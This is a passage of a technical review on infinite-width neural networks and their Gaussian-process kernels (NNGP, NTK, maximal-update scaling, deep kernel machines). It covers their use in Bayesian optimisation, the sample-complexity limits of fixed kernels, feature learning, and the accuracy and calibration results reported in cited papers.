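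The kernels were more competitive on scientific data. One task was to predict how mutations affect a virus that gene therapy uses to carry DNA into cells. The benchmark has six ways of splitting the data into training and test sets, and the kernel beat the best published result on three. On a benchmark of 400,000 molecules, a kernel for graph networks had an average precision of 0.265. Comparable finite networks scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the record was 0.301.

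This study evaluated the kernel's predictions but not its error bars. Predicting the mean requires solving one large system of equations per class, or ten for all of CIFAR-10, while the variance formula needs a separate solution for every test image. Adlam and colleagues acknowledged that variances and the marginal likelihood are harder to compute at this scale, and suggested drawing samples from the GP instead. They had measured good calibration in 2020, but on much less accurate kernels, so it may not carry over to the one that reached 91.2% accuracy.

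### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate, a model that predicts the outcome of settings nobody has tried. The surrogate must give good predictions and error bars from little data, so a model with an exact posterior suits the task. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared infinite-width networks with finite Bayesian networks, deep ensembles, deep kernels and ordinary GPs. The infinite network had three hidden layers of ReLU units and fixed weight variances. The ordinary GP used a Matérn kernel, which, like the squared exponential, depends on distance, but which gives rougher functions.

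On standard test functions, most with few input variables, the infinite network did slightly worse than the ordinary GP. Results on six practical problems were mixed. The infinite network did best of all on problems with many variables, including one where the search had to set the 6,320 weights of a small image classifier. Li and colleagues attributed this to its kernel, which doesn't rely on plain distance and has no settings to learn, an advantage when there are too few trials to learn them. One of their test functions was a random neural network, which probably favoured a neural network's kernel.

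They also compared means and error bars separately, using hybrids that took the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another. A hybrid with the infinite network's mean and the ordinary GP's uncertainty beat the ordinary GP on a range of problems. They concluded that infinite networks often have better means, while ordinary GPs have better uncertainty estimates. On the 6,320-variable problem, however, the infinite network was better at both.

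The ordinary GP may have been at a disadvantage there because of its length-scale prior. Li and colleagues scaled every variable to lie between 0 and 1 and gave the length-scale a prior with a mean of 0.5. Two random points in 6,320 dimensions are about 32 units apart, so at that length-scale the kernel gives them almost no correlation and the GP learns almost nothing from its trials. Later work found that ordinary GPs can do well with many variables if the prior allows longer length-scales as the number of variables grows.

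*Scalable Neural Network-based Blackbox Optimization* (Koratikere and Leifsson, 2025) compared its own method with baselines that included the infinite network and a GP with this correction. On two standard test functions with 10 to 50 variables, the infinite network had the worst median result of the five methods. On a third function, it beat the corrected GP every time. It had the best median on two more realistic problems, planning a rover's path with 100 variables and teaching a simulated robot to run with 102. On those two problems, the corrected GP became too slow and stopped after 1,500 trials, while the other methods continued to 2,000.

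Hirt, Suwanto and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning*, tuned a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. With 66 parameters, every surrogate clearly beat random search. With 546, a GP with a Matérn kernel was only marginally better than random. With 1,116, the GP was no better than random, and sampling a finite Bayesian network was too slow to try. The infinite network still found better controllers at that size, though its advantage had shrunk. These results come from 21 runs per method on a single simulated system.

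Other researchers now routinely include the infinite network in their comparisons. *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage* (2025) considers it for planning underground carbon dioxide storage. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) uses it as a baseline for surrogates built from language models, and notes that the infinite network does not learn features.

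## What a fixed kernel cannot learn

Under standard scaling, an infinitely wide network has unlimited capacity, but training does not change which inputs count as similar. MacKay worried about this limitation in 1998. If only a small part of the input affects the outcome, the network cannot learn to compare inputs by that part alone. Later work measured how much extra data the network needs as a result.

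### One relevant direction among a hundred

Suppose each input x is a list of 100 numbers and the output is z⁴, where z = u·x is a weighted sum of those numbers and u is an unknown vector of length 1. Someone who knew u could fit a polynomial in the single variable z from a handful of examples.

The kernel of a fully connected, infinitely wide network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so rotating all the inputs leaves it unchanged and it favours no direction over any other. This holds at any depth, for both the NNGP kernel and the NTK, if the starting weights are independent Gaussians.

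*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) analyzes how much data a rotation-invariant kernel needs when the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. With far fewer than d^(ℓ+1) examples, no method based on such a kernel can beat the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression, whose predictions equal a GP's posterior mean, does as well as that polynomial once there are far more than d^ℓ examples. The theorem holds in the limit of large d and omits constants.

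For example, z⁴ is the sum of two parts, 6z² − 3 and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. For Gaussian inputs, which behave much like points on a sphere when d is large, the first part is the best quadratic approximation to z⁴ and accounts for 75% of its variance. The kernel learns this part from somewhat more than 100² = 10,000 examples. The second part is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree three or less, and the kernel needs on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples to learn it.

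The reason is that the model must learn too many patterns at once. In 100 dimensions there are about 4.4 million independent patterns of degree four. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) assigns each pattern a learnability between 0 and 1, roughly the share of it that kernel regression captures. The learnabilities add up to at most the number of examples. A rotation-invariant kernel has the same learnability for all 4.4 million degree-four patterns, so with 10,000 examples it can capture at most about 0.2% of each, including the only one that matters here.

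After 10,000 examples, nearly all the prior variance in the degree-four patterns remains. The error bars may still have reasonable coverage if the prior gave those patterns the right total variance, but they would be much wider than they need to be given the data.

### How a network finds the direction

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that a finite network can do far better on such problems. To learn a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions, their network needs on the order of d²r + dr^p examples, up to logarithmic factors. For z⁴, about 10,000 examples are enough to learn the whole function and not just its quadratic part.

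Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains in two stages. After subtracting the mean and the best linear fit from the outputs, they take one large gradient step on the incoming weights. For a unit with weights w, the leading part of this step is proportional to the average of y(w·x)x over the data. With Gaussian inputs, this average approaches Hw, where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. For z⁴, H = 12uuᵀ, so

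Hw = 12(u·w)u

which points along u for almost any starting w. A penalty on the weights cancels their starting values in the same step, so only the new direction remains. The second stage trains only the last layer, which now has to fit a function of one variable.

Most of the data is needed to find the direction. A random w of length 1 overlaps with u by about 1/√d, or 0.1 in this example, so the signal is about that size. With n examples, the sampling noise in the average has length about √(d/n) over all d coordinates. This noise falls below the signal only when n exceeds d², which is 10,000 here.

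Once the network has found the direction, it can reuse that direction on a second task, whereas a fixed kernel gains nothing from the first. Damian and colleagues showed that learning a second polynomial, of degree p in the same r hidden variables, then takes on the order of r^p examples, regardless of the number of input variables.

The proof requires independent Gaussian inputs and an H that covers all the relevant directions. The harder target z⁴ − 6z² + 3 violates the second condition because its average second derivative is zero, so the first step doesn't find the relevant direction. Damian and colleagues gave a heuristic argument that, without this second condition, gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn some polynomials of degree p. For d = 100, that is only 10,000 examples at degree four but 100 million at degree eight.

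Lee, Oko and colleagues showed in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) that training twice on the same examples avoids this barrier. In a single gradient step on squared loss, the labels affect the update only through averages of y times some function of x. In a second step on the same example, the weights already depend on y, so y also appears inside the activation function and the network can use quantities such as y². For the harder target, y is uncorrelated with z², but y² is positively correlated with it, which reveals the direction. Learning any fixed polynomial of one direction then takes a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors.

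With 100 input variables and no constants, the results compare as follows:

| Method | Examples to learn z⁴ | Examples to learn z⁴ − 6z² + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Network trained in two stages | 10,000 | no guarantee |
| Network that reuses examples | 100 × logarithmic factors | 100 × logarithmic factors |

The theorem behind the last row uses specially chosen polynomial activation functions and trains the layers separately. Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 units on a cubic polynomial. Training repeatedly on the same examples, the network reached a low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but it failed even to find the direction when it saw each example only once, despite having far more data.

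### A lower bound for every Gaussian process

A modeller does not have to use a rotation-invariant kernel. Convolutional kernels, for instance, treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, proved a limit that applies to any kernel. They considered generalised additive models, functions of the form

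f(x) = h(g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d))

where h and every gᵢ are bounded functions of one variable with slopes no steeper than 1. The best possible error for this class shrinks like n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, and the deep GPs that Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber analysed achieve it. For an ordinary GP with mean zero, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than

n^(−(2+d)/(4+4d))

which is slower whenever d is at least 3. With ten input variables, halving the error takes 8 times as much data at the best rate and at least 12.7 times as much with a GP. For GPs built from wavelets, a standard family of localised waves, Giordano and colleagues proved a much worse rate of at best n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the error then takes at least 4,096 times as much data.

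The proof relies on how a GP handles noise. As in Freedman's example, the data give a noisy reading of each coefficient of the function, and here the coefficients belong to a fixed set of patterns defined by the kernel. The posterior mean multiplies each reading by a factor between 0 and 1 that the kernel and the noise level determine in advance. This factor scales the signal and the noise together, so it can't remove the noise without also removing the signal.

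Giordano and colleagues divided the input space into m cells and placed one small pyramid-shaped bump in each. Every bump is a generalised additive model, with gᵢ measuring the distance from the cell's centre along one axis and h turning the total distance into a height. The true function could be any one of these bumps, so the GP must be able to fit them all. Because the bumps don't overlap, no choice of patterns can represent all m with substantially fewer than m readings.

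Suppose there are 10,000 cells, each reading has a noise standard deviation of 0.001, and the true bump has size 0.1. The bump's reading is then about 100 standard deviations from zero, so it is easy to see which cell contains the bump. Keeping that reading and setting the others to zero gives an error of about 0.001. A GP multiplies each reading by a factor fixed in advance. The best factor is 0.5 for every cell, which loses half of the bump and keeps half of the noise in all 10,000 cells. The resulting error is about 0.071, or 71% of the bump's size.

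The gap the theorem guarantees is smaller than these numbers suggest. In four dimensions with a million observations, the construction has only 16 bumps, because the limit on slopes makes narrow bumps very small. The theorem is therefore more informative about how errors scale than about their size in practice. It is also a worst-case result, and it does not cover a GP applied to learned features.

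Giordano and colleagues point out that, because of the slower rate, a credible region for the whole function must either be far wider than the best methods require or miss the true function. Narrow, reliable intervals may still be possible for some simpler quantities, such as averages of the function.

### Why finite Bayesian networks can do better

Exact Bayesian inference gives the best possible predictions on average if the prior is right. Infinite Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary finite ones, so Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, suspected that their prior was wrong, in particular because it allows only one kernel.

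He illustrated this with a network that has four inputs, one hidden layer of H linear units and ten outputs. Let X be the matrix of inputs and W the matrix of first-layer weights. For a given W, each output is a GP with kernel matrix

XWWᵀXᵀ/H

so the first-layer weights act as kernel settings, and a Bayesian network averages over them. The matrix WWᵀ/H is an average over hidden units. In a narrow network it varies a great deal between draws from the prior, and the data can favour some draws over others. As H grows, it converges to a constant, and the model becomes ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

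Aitchison generated 20 data points from networks with one, two or four hidden units. Marginal likelihood and test performance were both best when the model had the same width as the network that generated the data. He then deliberately mismatched the model and the data, by generating the outputs from inputs 100 times larger than those given to the model, or from only the first of the four inputs. In both cases performance peaked at a finite width and then declined. When only the first input is relevant, a narrow network can learn to ignore the other three, but the infinite network always gives all four equal weight.

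For deep linear networks, the variance of the prior kernel is approximately proportional to the number of layers divided by the width. In a network with 16 layers of 1,024 units, a kernel entry with mean 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.18. With 100,000 units per layer, the standard deviation is about 0.02, so the prior leaves little room for the kernel to adapt to the data.

In the posterior too, when the width is much larger than the number of outputs, the similarities in the hidden layers stay close to those of the raw inputs, whatever the labels. This holds when averaging over the weights. Training that instead finds the single most probable weights can reshape the similarities at any width, though Aitchison noted that this extra freedom could lead to overfitting.

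Aitchison also examined a 34-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Before training, its similarity matrices were highly correlated with those of the infinite network at every layer. After training, the correlation was about 0.5 at the first layer and fell almost to zero at the top, where images from the same class had similar representations instead. Training had replaced the original kernel, although the comparison does not measure how much this contributed to the network's accuracy.

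### Separating width from capacity

Widening an ordinary network also increases its capacity, which makes the disadvantage of a fixed kernel hard to isolate. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Geoff Pleiss and John Cunningham avoided this problem by studying deep GPs. These can approximate any continuous function even with one unit per layer, so extra width changes only the prior.

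Wide deep GPs approach ordinary GPs, and a model with two layers and squared exponential kernels shows why. The second kernel depends on the average squared distance between the hidden outputs for two inputs. In a wide layer, that average hardly varies between draws. If k₁ is the first layer's kernel, the limiting kernel is

exp(k₁(x, x′) − 1)

A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between its inputs, so it assumes that the function varies equally everywhere. On noisy data from a step function, a deep GP with one hidden unit learned low similarity between points on opposite sides of the step and high similarity between points on the same side, and it fitted the jump. Deep GPs became gradually less able to do this as their width increased.

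Pleiss and Cunningham then tested two-layer models of different widths on six regression datasets with at most 1,000 training points. They gave all the models the same prior mean and covariance, and sampled the posteriors with a thorough Monte Carlo method so that poor approximations would not distort the comparison. Deep GPs generally had the best test log-likelihood with one or two hidden units, and Bayesian neural networks with 8 to 16. At greater widths, performance declined towards that of the limiting GP, although the experiment favoured the limiting GP by using kernel settings that maximised its marginal likelihood.

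Depth had the opposite effect. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data for models that again share the same prior mean and covariance (lower is better):

| Dataset | Ordinary GP | Two-layer deep GP | Three-layer deep GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.482 |
| Boston | 0.890 | 0.684 | 0.609 |
| Energy | 0.477 | 0.434 | 0.383 |
| Concrete | 0.663 | 0.573 | 0.620 |
| Power | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.251 |
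| PolTele | 0.476 | 0.381 | 0.318 |

The adaptable models gave better predictive distributions on five of the six datasets. On the power data, the ordinary GP did slightly better, so its fixed kernel apparently already suited the task.

The evidence from ordinary trained networks is weaker. On handwritten digits, accuracy peaked at a width of about 1,000 or less when the penalty on large weights was strong. With a very weak penalty, wider networks did as well or better, and accuracy was generally higher than with a strong one. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did best at a width of about 500, or at most 1,000. Pleiss and Cunningham kept the penalty fixed as the width changed because it represents the prior. If the penalty were retuned for each width, the decline might not appear.

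### When a fixed kernel is enough

These results seem hard to reconcile with the good performance of kernels on some image datasets. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) explained this performance by dropping the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions. Suppose the target depends on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along those directions as along the others. A rotation-invariant kernel then behaves as if the number of dimensions were the larger of d₀ and d/r².

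For example, suppose 10 of 100 directions matter and have 10 times the variance of the rest. The effective dimension is 10, so learning a degree-four polynomial takes on the order of 10⁴ examples instead of 100⁴. The kernel still compares inputs in all directions, but the irrelevant ones contribute much less.

Natural images have this kind of structure, because coarse shapes account for most of the variation between pixels and largely determine the label. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the explanation on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten categories. On the original images, two-layer networks and their kernels had similar accuracy. When they added noise to the fine detail of both the training and the test images, accuracy fell rapidly for the kernels and much less for the networks. The labels still depended on the coarse shapes, but those shapes no longer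 dominated the kernels' measure of similarity between images.

Simon and colleagues used two exponents to measure how well a kernel matches a task. They sorted the kernel's patterns by prior variance and found that the variance of the i-th pattern falls like i^(−α), while the target's squared coefficient falls like i^(−β). Draws from a GP prior have β = α, so a larger β means the task is easier than the prior implies. For a convolutional NTK on three standard image datasets, the two exponents were similar. The labels contained so little noise that fitting the training data almost perfectly gave the best predictions. When they added noise to the labels, a looser fit predicted better.

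In the same paper they proved a result that appears to contradict the case for finite width. They studied random feature regression, which draws k random hidden units, freezes them and fits only the last layer, with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is tuned for each k, the expected test error always falls as k grows, so infinite width is best. The proof applies to a formula for the test error that they derived non-rigorously, by treating the kernel's patterns as Gaussian random variables. On CIFAR-10 images, the measured errors matched the formula closely.

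There is no contradiction, because frozen hidden units have no learned features to lose. A finite set of them gives a noisy approximation to the infinite-width kernel, and adding more units reduces the noise. Aitchison's networks and the deep GPs can adapt their hidden layers at finite width, but widening them removes that ability.

Ghorbani and colleagues noted that even infinitely wide two-layer networks can learn functions that the corresponding fixed kernel cannot, if the starting weights and training steps do not follow the standard scaling.

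## Infinite-width limits that learn features

An infinitely wide network can still learn features if its output and learning rates scale differently with width. In 2018 several groups, among them Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen, derived the infinite-width limit of a network with one hidden layer whose output is an average over the hidden units. Researchers call this the mean-field limit, a term from physics, because each unit depends on the others only through their average behaviour. The units' weights keep changing during training however many units there are.

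### Dividing by the width

Under the scaling that leads to the NTK, the output is a sum over the H hidden units divided by √H, and training moves each weight by only about 1/√H. A higher learning rate does not help, because the small changes in the units all push the output in the same direction. A rate high enough to move every unit by about 1 would change the output by about √H, which is 100 for a network with 10,000 units.

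The mean-field version divides by H instead and multiplies the learning rate by H. With one input variable, incoming weights r_j and output weights v_j, the network computes

f(x) = (1/H) Σ v_j φ(r_j x)

The gradient with respect to r_j is now v_j φ′(r_j x) x/H. The higher learning rate cancels the H, so each r_j moves by an amount that does not depend on the width. The output also changes by about 1, because it is an average of H terms that each change by about 1. With 10,000 hidden units, typical sizes are:

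| | Dividing by √H | Dividing by H, learning rate × H |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in each hidden unit | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |

A network with linear units shows what this movement does to similarity. Suppose each input has two uncorrelated components, x₁ and x₂, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is 3x₁. Measure the similarity of two inputs by multiplying their hidden outputs and averaging over the units. If all the weights start as standard Gaussians, the similarity starts at x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. In the mean-field limit, training on squared error in very small steps ends with

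√10 x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′

In the similarity, the relevant component now counts about three times as much as the irrelevant one. For a target of ax₁, this factor is √(1 + a²), so a stronger signal changes the similarity more. Under the NTK scaling, the infinite network would learn the same target, but the similarity would not change.

### Maximal-update scaling and the dichotomy

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks of any depth. They considered every scheme in which the starting weights and learning rates of each layer vary as a power of the width. The scheme they recommend, maximal-update scaling, lets every layer change as much as it can without the outputs blowing up. For ordinary gradient descent, leaving out constants, it differs from the NTK scaling as follows:

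| Layer | Starting weights, NTK | Learning rate, NTK | Starting weights, maximal update | Learning rate, maximal update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | H |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√H | 1/H | 1/√H | 1 |
| Last | 1/√H | 1/H | 1/H | 1/H |

The last layer's initial weights are smaller by a factor of √H, and the learning rate for all earlier layers is larger by a factor of H. With one hidden layer, this is the mean-field scaling.

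Yang and Hu proved that if a scheme neither diverges nor leaves the function unchanged, its infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof covers tanh units and a smooth approximation to the ReLU, for a number of training steps that stays fixed as the width grows. A linear network in which only the first layer trains is an exception, because it does both.

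The dichotomy depends on an exponent r. In a network of width H, training changes the outputs of the last hidden layer by about H^(−r). The NTK scaling has r = 1/2, maximal-update scaling has r = 0, and every r above zero gives a fixed kernel in the limit. But when r is small, the change shrinks slowly as width grows. With r = 0.1 and 10,000 units, each unit's output would still change by about 0.4, so a finite network can learn features even if its infinite version would not. The default settings in PyTorch, a common software library, are an example. They require a learning rate that shrinks like 1/H to keep training stable, and the kernel is then fixed in the limit.

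Pretraining a network on one task to provide features for another is useless in a fixed-kernel limit, because the features stay random. Yang and Hu tested this on Word2Vec, which learns to represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. In the NTK limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the cities separated from the states. The infinite feature-learning network also completed word analogies more accurately than both the NTK limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its accuracy as they widened.

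### Training an infinite network

The Word2Vec network's limit is easy to compute because the network has a single linear hidden layer, but the limits of deep nonlinear networks are much harder to compute. A fixed kernel requires one similarity for each pair of examples. When features change, the equations require one for each pair of examples at each pair of training steps. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, that makes 10¹² entries per layer.

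Yang, Santacroce and Hu (2022), in *Efficient Computation of Deep, Nonlinear, Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features*, avoided this by restricting each gradient update to a low-dimensional subspace, which makes the limit computable. The computer stores the list of updates instead of an infinitely wide weight matrix, and the infinite network behaves roughly like a finite one that grows as training appends each gradient to its weights. On CIFAR-10 and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, they found that the infinite network outperformed finite networks trained in the normal way. These were fully connected networks, which are far less accurate on images than convolutional ones. Because the list of updates grows during training, memory use increases at least in proportion to the number of training steps, and computation time increases at least with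 the square of that number.

Another approach is to train finite networks of several widths under maximal-update scaling and see whether they agree. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) did this for image classifiers and language models in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, using the widest network in each group as a stand-in for the infinite one. On CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, networks with 128 or more channels per layer had nearly the same loss throughout a full pass through the data. Agreement required a width of about 512 for four passes through ImageNet and, for a language model, about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. All these widths are within the range used in practice, where GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

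Besides having similar average loss, wide networks gave similar outputs for individual test images and words, and their hidden layers had comparable feature similarities and attention patterns. In the image classifiers, the inputs to the hidden units started out Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian during training, yet their distribution was still nearly the same at different widths. This is good evidence that the feature-learning limit describes real networks better than the NTK does.

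On harder tasks the agreement broke down as training went on, with narrow networks falling behind first. Part of the gap came from random starting weights, which averaging an ensemble corrects for. But an ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so narrow networks also share errors. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, the training losses did not converge even at the largest widths, although test performance did.

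### Why the limit has no error bars

Maximal-update scaling describes how a network trains but does not give a posterior. Before training, the output is an average of H independent terms with mean zero, so it shrinks to zero as the width H grows. Under NTK scaling, the initial function instead stays random, and its distribution is the NNGP prior. Yang and Hu proved that every feature-learning limit in their family starts at zero and remains deterministic throughout training, which they call "incompatible with any Bayesian perspective".

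The same fact weakens deep ensembles, whose members usually differ because of their random starting weights. In the limit, those weights have no effect on the trained function. Vyas and colleagues found that the variance between networks with different starting weights falls in inverse proportion to the width. Making every member 100 times as wide would then reduce the standard deviation between members tenfold, without any new data. A user who reads disagreement as epistemic uncertainty would wrongly conclude that this uncertainty had fallen on unfamiliar inputs. Infinite ensembles under the NTK scaling do not have this problem, because their members keep different starting functions.

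### Deep kernel machines

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods*, started from Bayes' rule instead of gradient descent. They studied how deep Gaussian processes lose their learned features when the layers become infinitely wide. (Adam Yang, the first author, is not the Greg Yang of maximal-update scaling.)

Let G_l be the matrix of similarities between the training inputs in layer l, each an average over the layer's units. In a deep GP, the next layer depends on layer l only through G_l, so the whole model can be written in terms of these matrices. The usual infinite-width recursion sets G_l equal to K(G_(l−1)), the kernel matrix computed from the layer below. At a finite width H, other values are possible, but their probability density under the prior falls roughly like

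exp(−H × KL(N(0, G_l), N(0, K(G_(l−1)))))

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Probabilists call this a large-deviation result, because it gives the exponential rate at which departures from the average become improbable.

Suppose the recursion gives a single training input a prior variance of 1. For a variance of 2, the divergence is 0.153, which in a layer of 1,000 units makes the larger variance about 10⁶⁷ times less probable. An output of 3 is only about 7 times more likely under the larger variance. The penalty grows with the width but the evidence from the labels does not, so in the infinite-width limit the labels have no influence on the hidden layers.

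Adam Yang and colleagues restore the balance by letting the number of outputs grow with the width. Since real data have a fixed number of outputs, they copy the labels H times, which multiplies the log-likelihood by H too. Dividing everything by H gives the objective of a deep kernel machine:

log p(Y | G_L) − Σ ν_l KL(N(0, G_l), N(0, K(G_(l−1))))

The first term is the log-likelihood of the labels Y given the last similarity matrix, which is higher when that matrix explains the labels better. The second term pulls each layer's matrix towards its NNGP value. The weights ν_l set the strength of this pull, and as they go to infinity the model becomes the NNGP again. Training adjusts the matrices directly by gradient ascent, so the model has no hidden units or hidden weights.

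For an example, take two perpendicular inputs with the same label, 1, a single linear hidden layer, and noise variance 0.1. The inputs have similarity 1 with themselves and 0 with each other. Maximising the objective gives:

| Weight ν | Learned correlation between the two inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.008 |
| Infinite (NNGP) | 0 |

If the labels are 1 and −1 instead, the correlations are the same size but negative. The model has learned from the labels which inputs to treat as alike. In an ordinary Bayesian network with one set of labels, the width acts roughly like ν, so the table also shows how quickly an ordinary network loses this ability as it widens.

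Copying the labels has the same effect as observing infinitely many independent sets of outputs that all agree, so the posterior settles on a single value for each similarity matrix. The last layer is still a GP and still gives error bars, but these leave out any uncertainty about the learned similarities. Adam Yang and colleagues acknowledge that deep kernel machines "give only a point estimate", while deep GPs have a full posterior that protects them against overfitting. The risk of overfitting is therefore similar to that in deep kernel learning, which also fits a flexible kernel and then treats it as known.

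In tests, the learned matrices closely matched those of finite deep GPs sampled by Langevin dynamics, in most cases once the layers had at least 128 units. The objective can have several peaks when the kernel is nonlinear, but runs from very different starting points reached the same solution. The deep kernel machine had the lowest average error on all nine small regression datasets tested, though on one the difference from the NNGP was within the margin of error. On the yacht-drag data, its error was 0.58, compared with 0.94 for an NNGP of the same structure. On the protein dataset, the largest of the nine, the error fell only from 4.21 to 4.10. The comparison covered the accuracy of the predictions but not their error bars.

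### Scaling up to images

Optimising full similarity matrices takes time that grows with the cube of the number of examples, so Adam Yang and colleagues borrowed inducing points from deep GPs. Each layer learns a small similarity matrix for its inducing points and uses formulas like those of GP regression to predict all other similarities. The time then grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

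Convolutional kernels need a further step. Even ten CIFAR-10 images used as inducing points would give a matrix with 10,240 rows, one for each pixel. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2023), in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines*, used inducing points that have no pixels, and learned how to combine them into artificial image patches that the convolution can use. They then varied the weight ν in a model with 128 to 512 inducing points per layer:

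| Weight ν | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | NLL per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (NNGP) | 53.0% | 53.7% | 1.35 |
| 100 | 70.7% | 71.1% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 93.2% | 87.9% | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 98.4% | 89.5% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0.53 |

The rise from 53.7% to 89.8% exaggerates the value of learned features, because a fixed kernel performs poorly with only a few hundred inducing points. Fixed kernels computed on the full data had already reached 91.2%. Accuracy was best with almost no regularisation towards the NNGP, but the predicted probabilities were best at ν = 1. With ν below 1, the model overfitted, which damaged its confidence more than its choice of class.

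With 512 to 2,048 inducing points per layer and ν = 0.01, the model reached 92.7% accuracy, a record for kernel methods. Training took about 77 GPU hours, compared with 508 just to compute one of the leading fixed kernels. Its NLL was 0.65, worse than the 0.45 of a much smaller version with 86.8% accuracy. Milsom and colleagues suspected that the larger model had overfitted the training likelihood and become poorly calibrated. They noted that deep kernel machines are not truly Bayesian, because the copied labels do not match the real data.

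*Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) reduced the overfitting by adding noise. At each training step, the method replaced the learned similarity matrices of the inducing points with random matrices that average to the learned ones. The paper also made the calculation stable enough for faster, less precise arithmetic, so the model could train for 1,200 passes through the data instead of 200. Accuracy rose to 94.5%, about the same as a finite network of the same design trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

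Both papers evaluate the probabilities by log-likelihood, which depends on both accuracy and calibration. To separate the two, the last column below gives the NLL each model would have if it kept its predicted classes but assigned each one a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy, and divided the rest evenly among the other nine classes. A fully calibrated model cannot have a higher NLL than this, apart from chance variation in the test set.

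| Model | Test accuracy | NLL | NLL with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel machine, 2023 | 92.69% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024, 200 passes | 93.45% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024, 1,200 passes | 94.52% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Finite network, Adam | 94.55% | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| Finite network, ordinary gradient descent | 95.36% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The record model fails this test narrowly, and the 2023 model fails it by a wide margin. The 2024 version with shorter training passes easily, so gaining the last percentage point of accuracy made the probabilities worse. Milsom and colleagues correctly point out that their model's uncertainty is better than that of the network trained with Adam, but that network was extremely overconfident. A network trained with ordinary gradient descent and a penalty on large weights outperformed the record model on both measures.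 It also did better on CIFAR-100, with 79.4% accuracy compared with 75.3% and an NLL of 0.89 compared with 1.47. The finite network is also faster, at about 45 seconds per pass compared with 260.

Milsom and colleagues switch off the added noise when the model makes predictions, so it does not serve as a posterior over similarity matrices. Deep kernel processes, which Aitchison and colleagues introduced in 2021, do keep an approximate posterior over these matrices. Using a deep kernel process requires sampling a matrix at every layer, whereas a deep kernel machine's matrices are fixed once training ends.

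### Other Bayesian limits

Copying the labels is one way to stop the prior from overwhelming the data. Physicists and probabilists have studied other ways, using tools developed for large systems of interacting particles.

In one of these limits, the number of examples n grows in proportion to the width, so the evidence keeps pace with the prior. A network with one linear hidden layer and one output shows the effect. For given output weights, the function is a GP whose kernel is the NNGP kernel times a number s, the average squared output weight. Under the prior s is close to 1. Now suppose the observations are noiseless and typically twice as large as the NNGP expects, so the correct value of s is 4. In the limit, the posterior settles on

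| Examples per hidden unit | Scale s of the kernel |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (NNGP) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 |

The standard deviations grow with the square root of s. With as many examples as hidden units, they are 41% larger than the NNGP's, although they should be twice as large. This limit corrects part of an error that the ordinary infinite network cannot, and it requires solving only one equation for s. But multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change which inputs count as similar. Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky found the same kind of rescaling in deep linear networks with a single output. A network with several outputs can adapt its kernel in more ways, because different outputs can require different scales.

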